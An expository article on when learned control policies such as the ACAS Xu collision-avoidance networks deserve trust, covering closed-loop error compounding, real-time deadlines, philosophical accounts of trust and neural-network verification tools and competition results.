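# Trust in learned policies for real-time decision making

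## Learned policies and the demands of real-time decisions

A policy is a function from what a system observes to the action it takes. A simple thermostat policy, for example, turns the heating on below 19 degrees. A learned policy gets its rule from training rather than directly from an engineer. The function is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds whose numerical weights an algorithm has adjusted until the outputs suit the task. After training, the network keeps selecting actions as conditions change. It steers a car, turns an aircraft away from a collision or guides a robot arm, and each action takes effect before any person could review it. Engineers, regulators and computer scientists have used very different methods to try to establish whether such a policy deserves trust, including mathematical proof, trial runs and records of past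 operation.

A policy is what control engineers have long called a feedback controller, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, treat the two terms as synonyms. By their account, the combination of machine learning and control has grown over ten years from a research interest into a practical approach for many real systems. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, suggest that a learned policy could make the task-level choices while an older kind of adaptive controller keeps the joints or valves on target. Their candidates for this arrangement include legged robots on changing terrain, aerial and underwater vehicles, prostheses, and chemical plants whose feedstock varies. Baier, Christakis and colleagues, in *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, divide driving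 into three stages: perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do, and choosing and carrying out a manoeuvre. Researchers have tried neural networks at all three. For robot arms, a recent kind of policy is the vision-language-action model, a single large network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") to robot actions.

### States, actions and a game on squared paper

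The usual mathematical model for all of these is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a), a number that scores the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each state an action, or sometimes a probability for each action.

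Racetrack, a pencil-and-paper game that became a standard test problem in AI, is a small and complete example. A car must reach the goal line without crashing. It occupies a cell (x, y) of a grid and has a velocity (dx, dy) in cells per step. At each step the policy picks one of nine accelerations (ax, ay), with each component −1, 0 or 1. The acceleration is added to the velocity, and the new velocity is then added to the position. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues give an exact specification of a noisy version in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in “Deep Statistical Model Checking”*. In this version, the acceleration takes effect only with a fixed probability. Otherwise the car keeps its old velocity, as it might on a slippery road. The car crashes if it leaves the grid or if its path from the old cell to the new one touches a wall, so a fast car cannot jump over a barrier.

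Baier and colleagues acknowledge that Racetrack is very different from real driving. It has no traffic, weather or fuel gauge, and the policy receives the full map from above. They value it because researchers can compute things about it that nobody can compute about a real road, and can then add the missing features one at a time.

Sensors also capture only part of a real system's state. As Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, wear in a motor or build-up in a pipe affects what happens next, but there may be no sensor that measures it. The policy then works from observations, sometimes with a short history of them, and these can be identical in two different situations.

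### Learning from reward and learning from an expert

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and an algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much of it as possible over time. The quantity to maximise is the value

V(s) = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from state s,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A classic procedure alternates between two steps. The algorithm first estimates, for each state and action, the total reward that would follow if the system took that action now and kept to the current policy afterwards. It then changes the policy so that in every state it takes the action with the highest estimate. If the transition probabilities are known and the states few enough, this method (dynamic programming) finds the best policy. Otherwise the algorithm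 has to estimate from experience, and for physical machines that mostly means a simulator, provided a decent one exists.

The designer has to choose the reward carefully because it is only a proxy for what they want. In Racetrack, one might give 100 points for reaching the goal and subtract 50 for a crash. If the penalty is much larger, a car that never moves can score higher than one that tries to reach the goal and sometimes crashes.

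Imitation learning trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. The expert may be a human driver or a slow but good planning program. The demonstrations are converted into pairs of observations and actions, and ordinary supervised learning trains a network to predict the expert's action from the observation.

### ACAS Xu

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that steer aircraft clear of each other. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, is a widely studied learned policy. Its designers modelled the encounter between the aircraft (the "ownship") and an intruder as a Markov decision process and solved it by dynamic programming, which produced a huge table of scores.

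Seven quantities describe the encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, the speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table holds a score for each of five advisories at every combination of these values. "Clear of conflict" means no avoidance turn. The other four are weak left and weak right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns, at 3. Every second, the system issues the advisory with the best score.

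Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 gigabytes, while they estimate that existing certified avionics have room for about 120 megabytes. They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut storage by a further factor of about 1,000, to 2.4 megabytes.

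The training objective matters to anyone who wants to judge the policy later. In many situations the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a network can estimate every score almost correctly and still issue the wrong turn. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised a rival's. The network then matched the table's turning advisories in 90 to 94 per cent of cases, against 72 to 74 per cent with the ordinary squared error.

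Their single large network took fifty times as long as a table lookup. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one of the 45 runs for any given state, which brought the time back to roughly that of the table lookup. Each small network has six hidden layers, with 45 units per layer in the 2018 description and 50 in the version that most later researchers have analysed.

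*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines that later version, whose networks compress an early prototype. The decision logic used in operation is stored in certified tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). Researchers still return to the 45 networks because they are small and public, and because the task is serious.

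### The closed loop

An open-loop controller carries out a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens. A policy runs in closed loop, choosing an action from each observation, and that action changes the world and so affects the next observation. In ACAS Xu, an advisory affects later inputs in two ways. The resulting maneuver, such as a left turn, changes the geometry of the encounter, and the advisory becomes an input one second later that determines which of the networks runs.

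A learned policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next. By contrast, if an image classifier labels a cat as a dog, the next photograph is the same as it would have been anyway. Its developers can therefore measure the error rate on a random sample of photographs and expect about the same rate on the rest. The statistics of supervised learning rely on this independence. With a driving policy, a slightly wrong steering command puts the car slightly off line, where the camera captures a view that the expert's demonstrations may never have contained. The next command is then more likely to be wrong as well.

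*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a learned policy's errors can compound. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and then runs by itself for T steps. If its inputs were independent, it would be expected to make about Tε mistakes. In closed loop, where its actions affect its later inputs, the expected number can grow as T²ε. At each step the policy has a chance of roughly ε of leaving the expert's path, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step, of which there may be nearly T. For a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the first formula gives 0.1 mistakes and the second gives 100. The second formula is an upper bound, but some problems do show quadratic growth, so a better proof could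 not rule it out for this simple kind of imitation.

The DAgger algorithm (for "dataset aggregation") is meant to keep a learned policy's mistakes from compounding by changing where the training data come from. The learned policy chooses the actions, and the expert labels the resulting situations with the action the expert would have taken. These pairs join the dataset, a new policy is trained on all the data so far, and the process repeats. The error rate ε is now measured on situations that the policy itself brings about. The policy's extra cost over T steps, relative to the expert, is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and mistakes do not compound. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and DAgger loses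 its advantage.

### Deadlines, and actions that stay taken

In Racetrack, a delay of one step can sharply reduce the chance of recovery. Suppose a car is travelling at three cells per step towards a wall that spans the track, and each attempt to accelerate or brake has a one-in-five chance of failing. With three free cells ahead, the car must brake successfully three times in a row, which happens with probability 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. No policy can do better from there, however well trained. Starting to brake one step earlier, with six free cells ahead and before the situation looked dangerous, would have raised the chance of stopping in time to about 86 per cent.

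A real-time policy must issue each action by a deadline, after which the action is no longer useful. The deadline is often the end of the control period, the time between one decision and the next. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give times ranging from milliseconds for a physical robot to minutes for the control of a building. A method that would choose better actions, such as a long search through possible futures, is unusable if it cannot finish by the deadline. Sensors and actuators add further delays. A car at 30 metres per second covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so even the best action for the situation the sensors measured may no longer be right when it takes effect.

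ACAS Xu has one second to produce each advisory. In that time it may have to handle up to 30 intruders, and it evaluates several possible states for each because its sensors are imprecise. Julian and colleagues put the total at hundreds of network evaluations per second, each taking 0.6 milliseconds for the large network on a modern computer. Old avionics are slower.

Averages can mislead here too. Boniol and colleagues timed the small networks on ten million random encounters. On the BeagleBone Green, a small embedded board, an evaluation took 0.51 milliseconds on average and 16.4 milliseconds at worst. Three hundred evaluations would take about 0.15 seconds at the average time and nearly five seconds at the worst. Three hundred worst cases in a row are unlikely, but an engineer who has to promise an answer every second needs a bound on the total time, which the mean doesn't provide. Deciding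 what the system should do if the answer is late is a separate design problem.

There is also little time to recover from a bad start. The networks cover encounters at distances up to 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at that top speed, close the whole distance in about 25 seconds, which is time for 25 advisories.

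Most real-time policies make many decisions, so small chances of failure add up. At ten decisions a second, a policy makes 36,000 in an hour. Suppose each decision fails with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in an hour is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^36,000, or about 3.5 per cent. In 100 hours, it rises to about 97 per cent. To reduce the chance of failure in an hour to one in a million, the designers would need a failure probability of about one in 36 billion per decision.

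This calculation assumes for convenience that failures are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, because successive decisions concern nearly the same situation. Clustering cannot raise the chance of at least one failure in an hour above 3.6 per cent, the sum of the individual chances, and may lower it considerably. But it makes an hour with any failure more likely to contain several in a row, and a car that could recover from one wrong command may not recover from ten. The one-in-a-million error rate must also hold in the situations that the policy's own decisions lead to. An error rate measured on recordings of a careful human driver is a different quantity, and probably smaller.

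## What it means to trust a policy, and what would justify it

A policy's specification states precisely what it must or must not do, and its operating domain is the range of conditions for which its makers intend it. The policy is trustworthy if it meets its specification throughout that domain. A person trusts the policy if they expect it to meet the specification and accept the risk that it will not, and they rely on it when they let it decide. A pilot can be wrong about how often a policy fails in the situations it actually meets, so trusting a policy does not make it trustworthy. Reliance is also separate from trust, because people use machines they doubt and ignore machines they trust.

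If no other bus runs, someone may ride in a driverless shuttle they distrust. People can also trust someone or something that isn't trustworthy. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but their trust did not make her competent.

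### Matching trust to capability

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research from psychology, sociology and engineering, Lee and See define trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with other things that affect behaviour, such as workload or an operator's confidence in their own skill. They argue that beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller completely but have no time to engage it.

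Trust that exceeds capability tends to lead to misuse, which is reliance on automation where it cannot do the job. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of capability tends to lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), a survey of ways machines can influence their users' trust, also uses "abuse" for deciding to deploy a system where it is unsuitable, a mistake that a manager can make without operating the system.

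Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a new version of a driving policy fails a tenth as often as the old one and drivers trust it only slightly more, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions of a system (functional specificity) and follows changes in its capability over time or between situations (temporal specificity). Suppose the policy fails once in 100,000 kilometres on dry roads and once in 1,000 in heavy rain. A driver whose trust stays at the level that suits its average performance has good calibration overall but poor specificity, because they trust the policy too much in the rain and too little in the dry.

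Deadlines limit how specific a person's trust can be. Nobody can revise their opinion of a policy ten times a second, and attention tends to lapse when a machine rarely needs help. People can vary their trust with conditions they recognise in advance, such as rain or a type of road. Distinctions that must be made faster than a person can make them require a component that checks the policy while it runs.

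Lee and See identify three grounds for trusting a system: performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Trust based on several of these is usually more stable than trust based on one. People also infer one from another, for instance by using what they know about how a machine works to estimate how well it will perform. Such inferences are weaker for a learned policy, because its designers convey their purpose to it only through a reward or a set of demonstrations. Most of the case for trusting it therefore has to rest on performance.

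### Warranted trust and the polished display

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep some contract. A contract is any behaviour, agreed or assumed, that the person expects from the system in a given context. For a policy, it amounts to the specification together with the operating domain.

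This account allows trust in a system with a poor overall record. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time but whose correct answers follow a pattern that users can learn. Similarly, if a robot arm picks up nearly every box but hardly any bags, someone who knows this can trust it with boxes even if it fails on half of all objects.

In their terms, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose a test in which an experimenter measures a person's trust, changes the system's real ability to keep the contract, and measures the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

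An experiment could test whether pilots' trust in a collision-avoidance policy is warranted. Pilots would spend an afternoon using the policy with an excellent display that shows the intruder's path and the recommended turn. They would meet no difficult encounters and come away trusting the system. The experimenter would then replace the network with one that turns the wrong way in a certain kind of encounter, leaving the display unchanged. If the pilots' trust stayed the same, it came from the display and is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues note that good displays and good systems often go together, since a well-funded project can afford both. But the correlation fails when a project spends its money only on the display. They also cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

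By this criterion, the pilots' trust was unwarranted even if the original network was excellent. Nothing bad would have come of their trust, but only by luck, and they would have kept trusting a worse network that replaced it. This matters in practice because manufacturers do change the networks, and an update can leave the display unchanged.

The criterion is also too easy to satisfy if read literally, because it requires only that some change in capability could alter the trust, and almost anyone's trust would fall after enough crashes. It is more useful to know how large the change must be and how soon people respond. Suppose an update raises a policy's failure rate from once in 100,000 hours to once in 10,000. A pilot who flies 1,000 hours with the worse version still has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Personal experience therefore cannot give pilots warranted trust in a very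 safe policy. They need evidence that others have gathered, from far more hours or by other means.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust extrinsic when it rests on a system's behaviour under evaluation, and intrinsic when a person understands how the system reaches its decisions and finds that the process matches their idea of good reasoning. A patient might trust a doctor extrinsically because of a long history of correct diagnoses, or intrinsically because the doctor cites respectable research for a recommendation. Extrinsic trust is in essence trust in the evaluation, so it requires test cases that resemble those in which people will later depend on the system. This is harder to achieve for a policy that runs in closed loop, because its own actions help determine which cases it will face.

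Experiments on people's trust need a measure of the system's capability for the same reason. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) excluded studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation. Without knowing how good the system was, nobody could say whether a rise in trust was an improvement. The review kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers and found no field studies among them.

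### Whether a machine can be an object of trust

Many philosophers would reject the phrase "trust in a policy". Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust someone is to depend on their good will, and to accept that they could do harm while expecting that they won't. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Similarly, shoppers who no longer trust other customers can still rely on those customers' fear of the security guards.

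Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the distinction to machines using three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do what one is counting on, whatever their motive. The affective account adds that they act from good will, and the normative account adds that they have an obligation to do it and deserve blame if they fail. AI systems satisfy the rational account, since people can have confidence in them, judge them competent and be vulnerable to what they do. But Ryan regards this as reliance rather than trust. Machines fail the other two accounts because they have no feelings towards their users and cannot bear moral responsibility. He also worries that if people call a machine trustworthy, its developers and operators may find it easier to deny responsibility for the harm it does. He does not object to trusting the developers and operators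 themselves.

One reply to the view that betrayal is essential to trust appeals to ordinary speech. According to *Trustworthy AI: Responses to Commentators*, people readily say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why all these people are mistaken. This is fairly weak evidence, since people also say they trust a ladder and may only mean that it will hold.

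Other replies look for something more than reliability that does not require good will. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises the view of Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their view, a machine's obligations come from the function its designers intended and from the function it has acquired through a history of successful performance. Durán and Pozzi describe the philosopher Philip Nickel's account, in which users give a system discretion to decide, while its designers bear the obligations that go with that discretion. This account answers much of Ryan's worry about responsibility. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues accept that a purely predictive notion can hardly separate trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI. They propose treating trust in AI and trust between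 people as distinct notions with a common core.

This disagreement makes little difference to someone deciding whether to deploy a policy. Lee and See's attitude is close to what Ryan calls the rational account, and anyone who agrees with Ryan can replace "warranted trust" with "justified reliance" but will need the same evidence. Ryan's point about responsibility does matter in practice, because a claim that a policy is trustworthy is worth more if a named person or company takes responsibility for it.

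### Reliance without understanding

Another dispute is whether justified reliance requires knowing how the policy works. Durán and Pozzi contrast two positions. Defenders of transparency want to reveal an algorithm's internal workings so that people can base their beliefs about its outputs on them. Computational reliabilists accept that the workings may stay opaque. They hold that people can be justified in believing the outputs if the process that produces them is reliable, and that reliability can be judged without looking inside, from indicators such as the system's technical robustness, its fit with established scientific practice in computing, and the way a scientific community comes to accept its results.

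Reliabilism suits neural networks because no one can read a rule from their thousands or billions of weights. Its weak point is the inference from past to future performance. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust "naïve" if it rests only on having seen a technology perform well, because it assumes that future events will be like past ones. A policy's record supports that assumption only if the weights are the same, the conditions are similar and the policy has run long enough for failures to appear. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* builds time into a reliabilist account because a system's trustworthiness may change. On that account, confidence in the system remains justified only if the process that forms that confidence is itself reliable. A good understanding of the mechanism could help where the record is limited, since it might give some reason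 to expect particular behaviour in untried conditions.

### What a claim of trustworthiness must contain

"This policy is safe" is too vague to prove or refute without a specification. For a real-time policy, the specification usually has several parts. Safety requirements rule out bad events, such as leaving the road. Performance requirements specify useful events that must happen. Without them, a Racetrack car that never moves would meet the specification. Robustness means that the policy still meets the other requirements when its observations or conditions are slightly off. Timeliness means that every action arrives by its deadline.

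The claim must also state an operating domain, preferably in terms that a person or a sensor can recognise on the spot, such as "dry motorways in daylight". A driver cannot tell whether conditions are "similar to the training data". The claim also needs a degree of confidence, which is the strength of the evidence for the stated failure rate. For example, it might state that the policy causes at most one crash in a million hours, with 95 per cent confidence. Finally, it needs a comparison with whatever would otherwise make the decision, such as a human driver, an older controller or an emergency stop.

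These elements come together in a decision rule. If π is the policy and f the fallback, then rely on π when

expected loss under π < expected loss under f.

Suppose a delivery vehicle's fallback is to pull over and wait for a remote operator. Waiting costs 25 dollars an hour in lost deliveries, and a parked vehicle is still involved in a crash once in a million hours. At a million dollars per crash, the fallback's expected loss is 26 dollars an hour. A driving policy that crashes once in 100,000 hours has an expected loss of 10 dollars an hour. Judged by expected loss, the policy is the better choice, even though it crashes ten times as often.

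If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests missed something and the true rate is one crash in 1,000 hours, the expected loss becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 109 dollars an hour, and the vehicle should pull over. The most likely rate is still one crash in 100,000 hours, but relying on the policy makes sense only if the chance of the higher rate is below about 1.6 per cent. More evidence can therefore change the decision by changing that chance, even if the most likely rate stays the same.

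The rule assumes a fallback that can act in time. A human who needs several seconds to take over cannot replace a policy that must brake now, and any losses during the handover count as losses from the fallback. The rule also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. A pedestrian who gains nothing from cheap deliveries might reasonably object, and a regulator may want to cap the crash risk before anyone compares totals.

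### Kinds of evidence and the premises they supply

In their 2021 workshop slides, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent and Hoffmann, researchers in AI planning (the study of how machines can choose sequences of actions), ask, "But what about trust in a learned neural network action policy?" They list explanation, visualization, shielding, testing and verification. Under verification they include proofs about single decisions, proofs about what a policy can lead to within n steps, and statistical guarantees.

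Israelsen and Ahmed define an assurance as any property or behaviour of a machine that can raise or lower a user's trust. Their survey covers "soft" assurances, which are meant to affect users, rather than "hard" ones, which are structured evidence, usually for certification, that a system meets its design specification. They arrange the soft assurances in seven classes, from integral ones, which are part of how the machine does its job, to supplemental ones, which have no direct effect on its performance. One of their integral examples is a learning vehicle that slows down when its estimated risk of collision rises. Slowing down reduces the danger and shows people that the vehicle is responding to it. A supplemental assurance can only change what people think, so it carries the same risk as the polished display. Israelsen and Ahmed would prefer designers to calibrate users' behaviour rather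 than their reported trust, since the two can differ.

Visualization is a form of inspection, and a shield is a kind of run-time check. Statistical guarantees come from sampled runs, so they fit more naturally with testing than with proof. The methods then differ in the premise each supplies to an argument for reliance:

- Verification supplies the premise that no case in a stated set fails. The set may leave out cases that occur in use, and the mathematical model may differ from the real machine.
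- Testing supplies the premise that few of the sampled cases failed. To get from there to a failure rate in use, one has to assume that the sample resembles use. A deliberate search for failures has a different logic: one counterexample refutes a claim that the policy never fails, whereas an unsuccessful search supports the claim only as far as the search was thorough.
- Explanation supplies an account of why the policy acts as it does. The account has to be true of the policy, and not merely plausible to the person who receives it.
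- Inspection supplies a finding about what the policy has learned, which an expert obtains by examining its structure, internal states or recorded behaviour.
- Run-time checks supply the premise that this action is acceptable now. They deal with the situation that has actually arisen, but they have to finish before the deadline and have something acceptable to substitute.

Some of these premises translate directly into the probabilities used in the decision rule. If a proof shows that a policy is safe in 99 per cent of an aircraft's encounters, and the policy fails in one in 1,000 of the rest, the overall rate is one failure in 100,000 encounters. A run-time check that catches nine in ten of those failures and substitutes a safe action reduces the rate to one in a million. This calculation assumes that the proof uses an accurate model of the aircraft, that the tests behind the one-in-1,000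 figure resemble the encounters the proof leaves out, and that the check catches these failures as reliably as it caught others. Engineers write such reasoning down as structured safety arguments so that others can challenge each step.

Explanation and inspection can help show whether the numbers in this calculation apply, though they add no number themselves. If an inspector finds that a driving policy keeps its lane by following the shadow of the guard rail, the policy's failure rate on sunny test days is a poor guide to its failure rate on cloudy ones.

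## Proofs about a single decision

A neural-network verifier takes a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y, and checks whether f(x) lies in Y for any x in X. Any such x is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. If there is none, the policy cannot produce a forbidden output anywhere in X, even though X usually contains too many inputs to test one by one.

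*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that navigates by lidar and can go forward, left or right. X contains every reading that sensor noise could produce when an obstacle is directly ahead, and Y contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, X might be all encounters in which an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, and Y the outputs that produce "clear of conflict". The proof covers a single decision and leaves out how the aircraft got into that situation and how its turn affects the next observation.

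A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it can prove every true property. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a program that searches for counterexamples and reports the property as true whenever it finds none is complete, since a true property has no counterexamples.

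### Solving for a counterexample

Most verification methods assume a network whose only nonlinear parts are rectified linear units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when it passes a positive number on unchanged and inactive when it replaces a negative number with zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can then quickly check whether any input in X produces an output in Y, as long as linear inequalities describe both sets. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so a solver that tried every combination would have to solve about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs.

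Katz, Barrett and colleagues avoided most of this work in *Reluplex* (2017), a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programming. Reluplex first solves the linear problem while ignoring the link between each unit's input and output, then repairs the units whose values disagree. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, the linear equations often imply bounds that fix a unit in one state. The solver has to split the problem into an active and an inactive case for only some of the remaining units.

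A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show this:

- x1 lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.
- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).
- The safety margin is m = 1.15 − h1 − h2, and the policy is safe if m is always above zero.

A counterexample would need h1 + h2 to reach 1.15. If the solver ignores the ReLU links, it can propose x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0, h1 = 1.15 and h2 = 0. But h1 can't be 1.15 for these inputs, because ReLU(0.4) is 0.4. The input ranges imply that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are never below 0.2, so both units are always active. Then h1 + h2 equals 2 × x1, which is at most 1, so no counterexample exists. The solver never had to check a case with an inactive unit.

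Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, and its developers tested it on ACAS Xu. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of units. The verification problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked on every network would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method, including logic puzzles. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test cases made by turning random logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies its formula. Verifiers often succeed in practice because trained policies are usually easier cases than these.

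### Bounding the output

Bound propagation starts from the input ranges and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network can produce. If the final range does not overlap Y, this proves the property. If it does overlap Y, the result is inconclusive, because the range may include outputs that never occur.

In the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and so do h1 and h2. The margin is therefore at least 1.15 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.05, which doesn't prove that it is always positive. The calculation assumes h1 and h2 can both reach 0.6 at once, but h1 does so only when x2 is 0.1 and h2 only when x2 is −0.1.

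When a result is inconclusive, branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. If x2 lies between −0.1 and 0, then h1 is at most 0.5 and h2 at most 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.05. The other half gives the same bound with h1 and h2 exchanged. The two halves cover all of X, so the policy is safe.

A symbolic method gives a better bound without splitting. Plain intervals ignore that h1 and h2 depend on the same x2. The symbolic method keeps the formulas h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 and adds them before inserting any numbers. The x2 terms cancel, leaving m = 1.15 − 2 × x1, which gives a lower bound of 0.15, the true minimum of m.

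If a unit can be either active or inactive, no single linear formula describes it exactly, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. Suppose x2 could range from −0.4 to 0.4. The input z of each unit then lies between −0.1 and 0.9, and over that range ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.9z + 0.09. Adding this bound for both units makes x2 cancel again:

h1 + h2 ≤ 1.8 × x1 + 0.18 ≤ 1.08.

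The margin is therefore at least 0.07. This bound is lower than the true minimum of 0.15, but it still proves that the margin is positive. Plain intervals give a lower bound of −0.65, and repeatedly halving the x2 range would require eight pieces to get a positive bound.

Splitting the range of one input into eight pieces makes only eight boxes to check. Doing the same for all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network would make 32,768, and a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs. Verifiers for larger networks therefore often split on the state of a unit instead, treating it as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines these splits with linear bounds. It computes the bounds on graphics processors and tightens them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks.

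### What current tools can prove

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, is the main comparison of these tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, the organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and scored nothing if it ran out of time. If two tools gave conflicting results, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, and the others received proportionally fewer.

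α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points on the 16 main benchmarks, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. It solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95 per cent. But 1,080 of these instances came from a single benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and the results elsewhere varied widely. The following selection, drawn from the tables by Kaulen and colleagues, includes two benchmarks from outside the main track:

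| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

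The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The size of X matters at least as much, and some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel change. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robot cameras, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances, but these instances involve camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera moves much further than that between two frames. The percentages also depend on how people chose the instances. The developers of α,β-CROWN supplied the three smaller image benchmarks in the table after removing properties that a simple version of their method could already prove.

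Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark show how much verification tools have improved. The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks fail about a quarter of the checks even though they match their source table in most situations. Whether an aircraft would ever reach one of these counterexamples depends on the closed loop.

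These proofs are done before deployment, so they use none of the time available for a decision. Deadlines help somewhat, because a network small enough to run quickly on old avionics is also easier to verify. But a proof applies only to the exact weights the verifier analysed, so retraining the policy means running the verifier again.

Verifiers also have bugs. Every property in the SoundnessBench benchmark is false, because its designers planted counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. NeuralSAT declared 12 of the 50 properties proven, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, declared 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had proposed the benchmark. Anyone can quickly check a counterexample, but users have to trust a tool that reports a property as proven without showing the proof. Kaulen and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that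 tools also output their proofs so that a separate, simpler program could check them.

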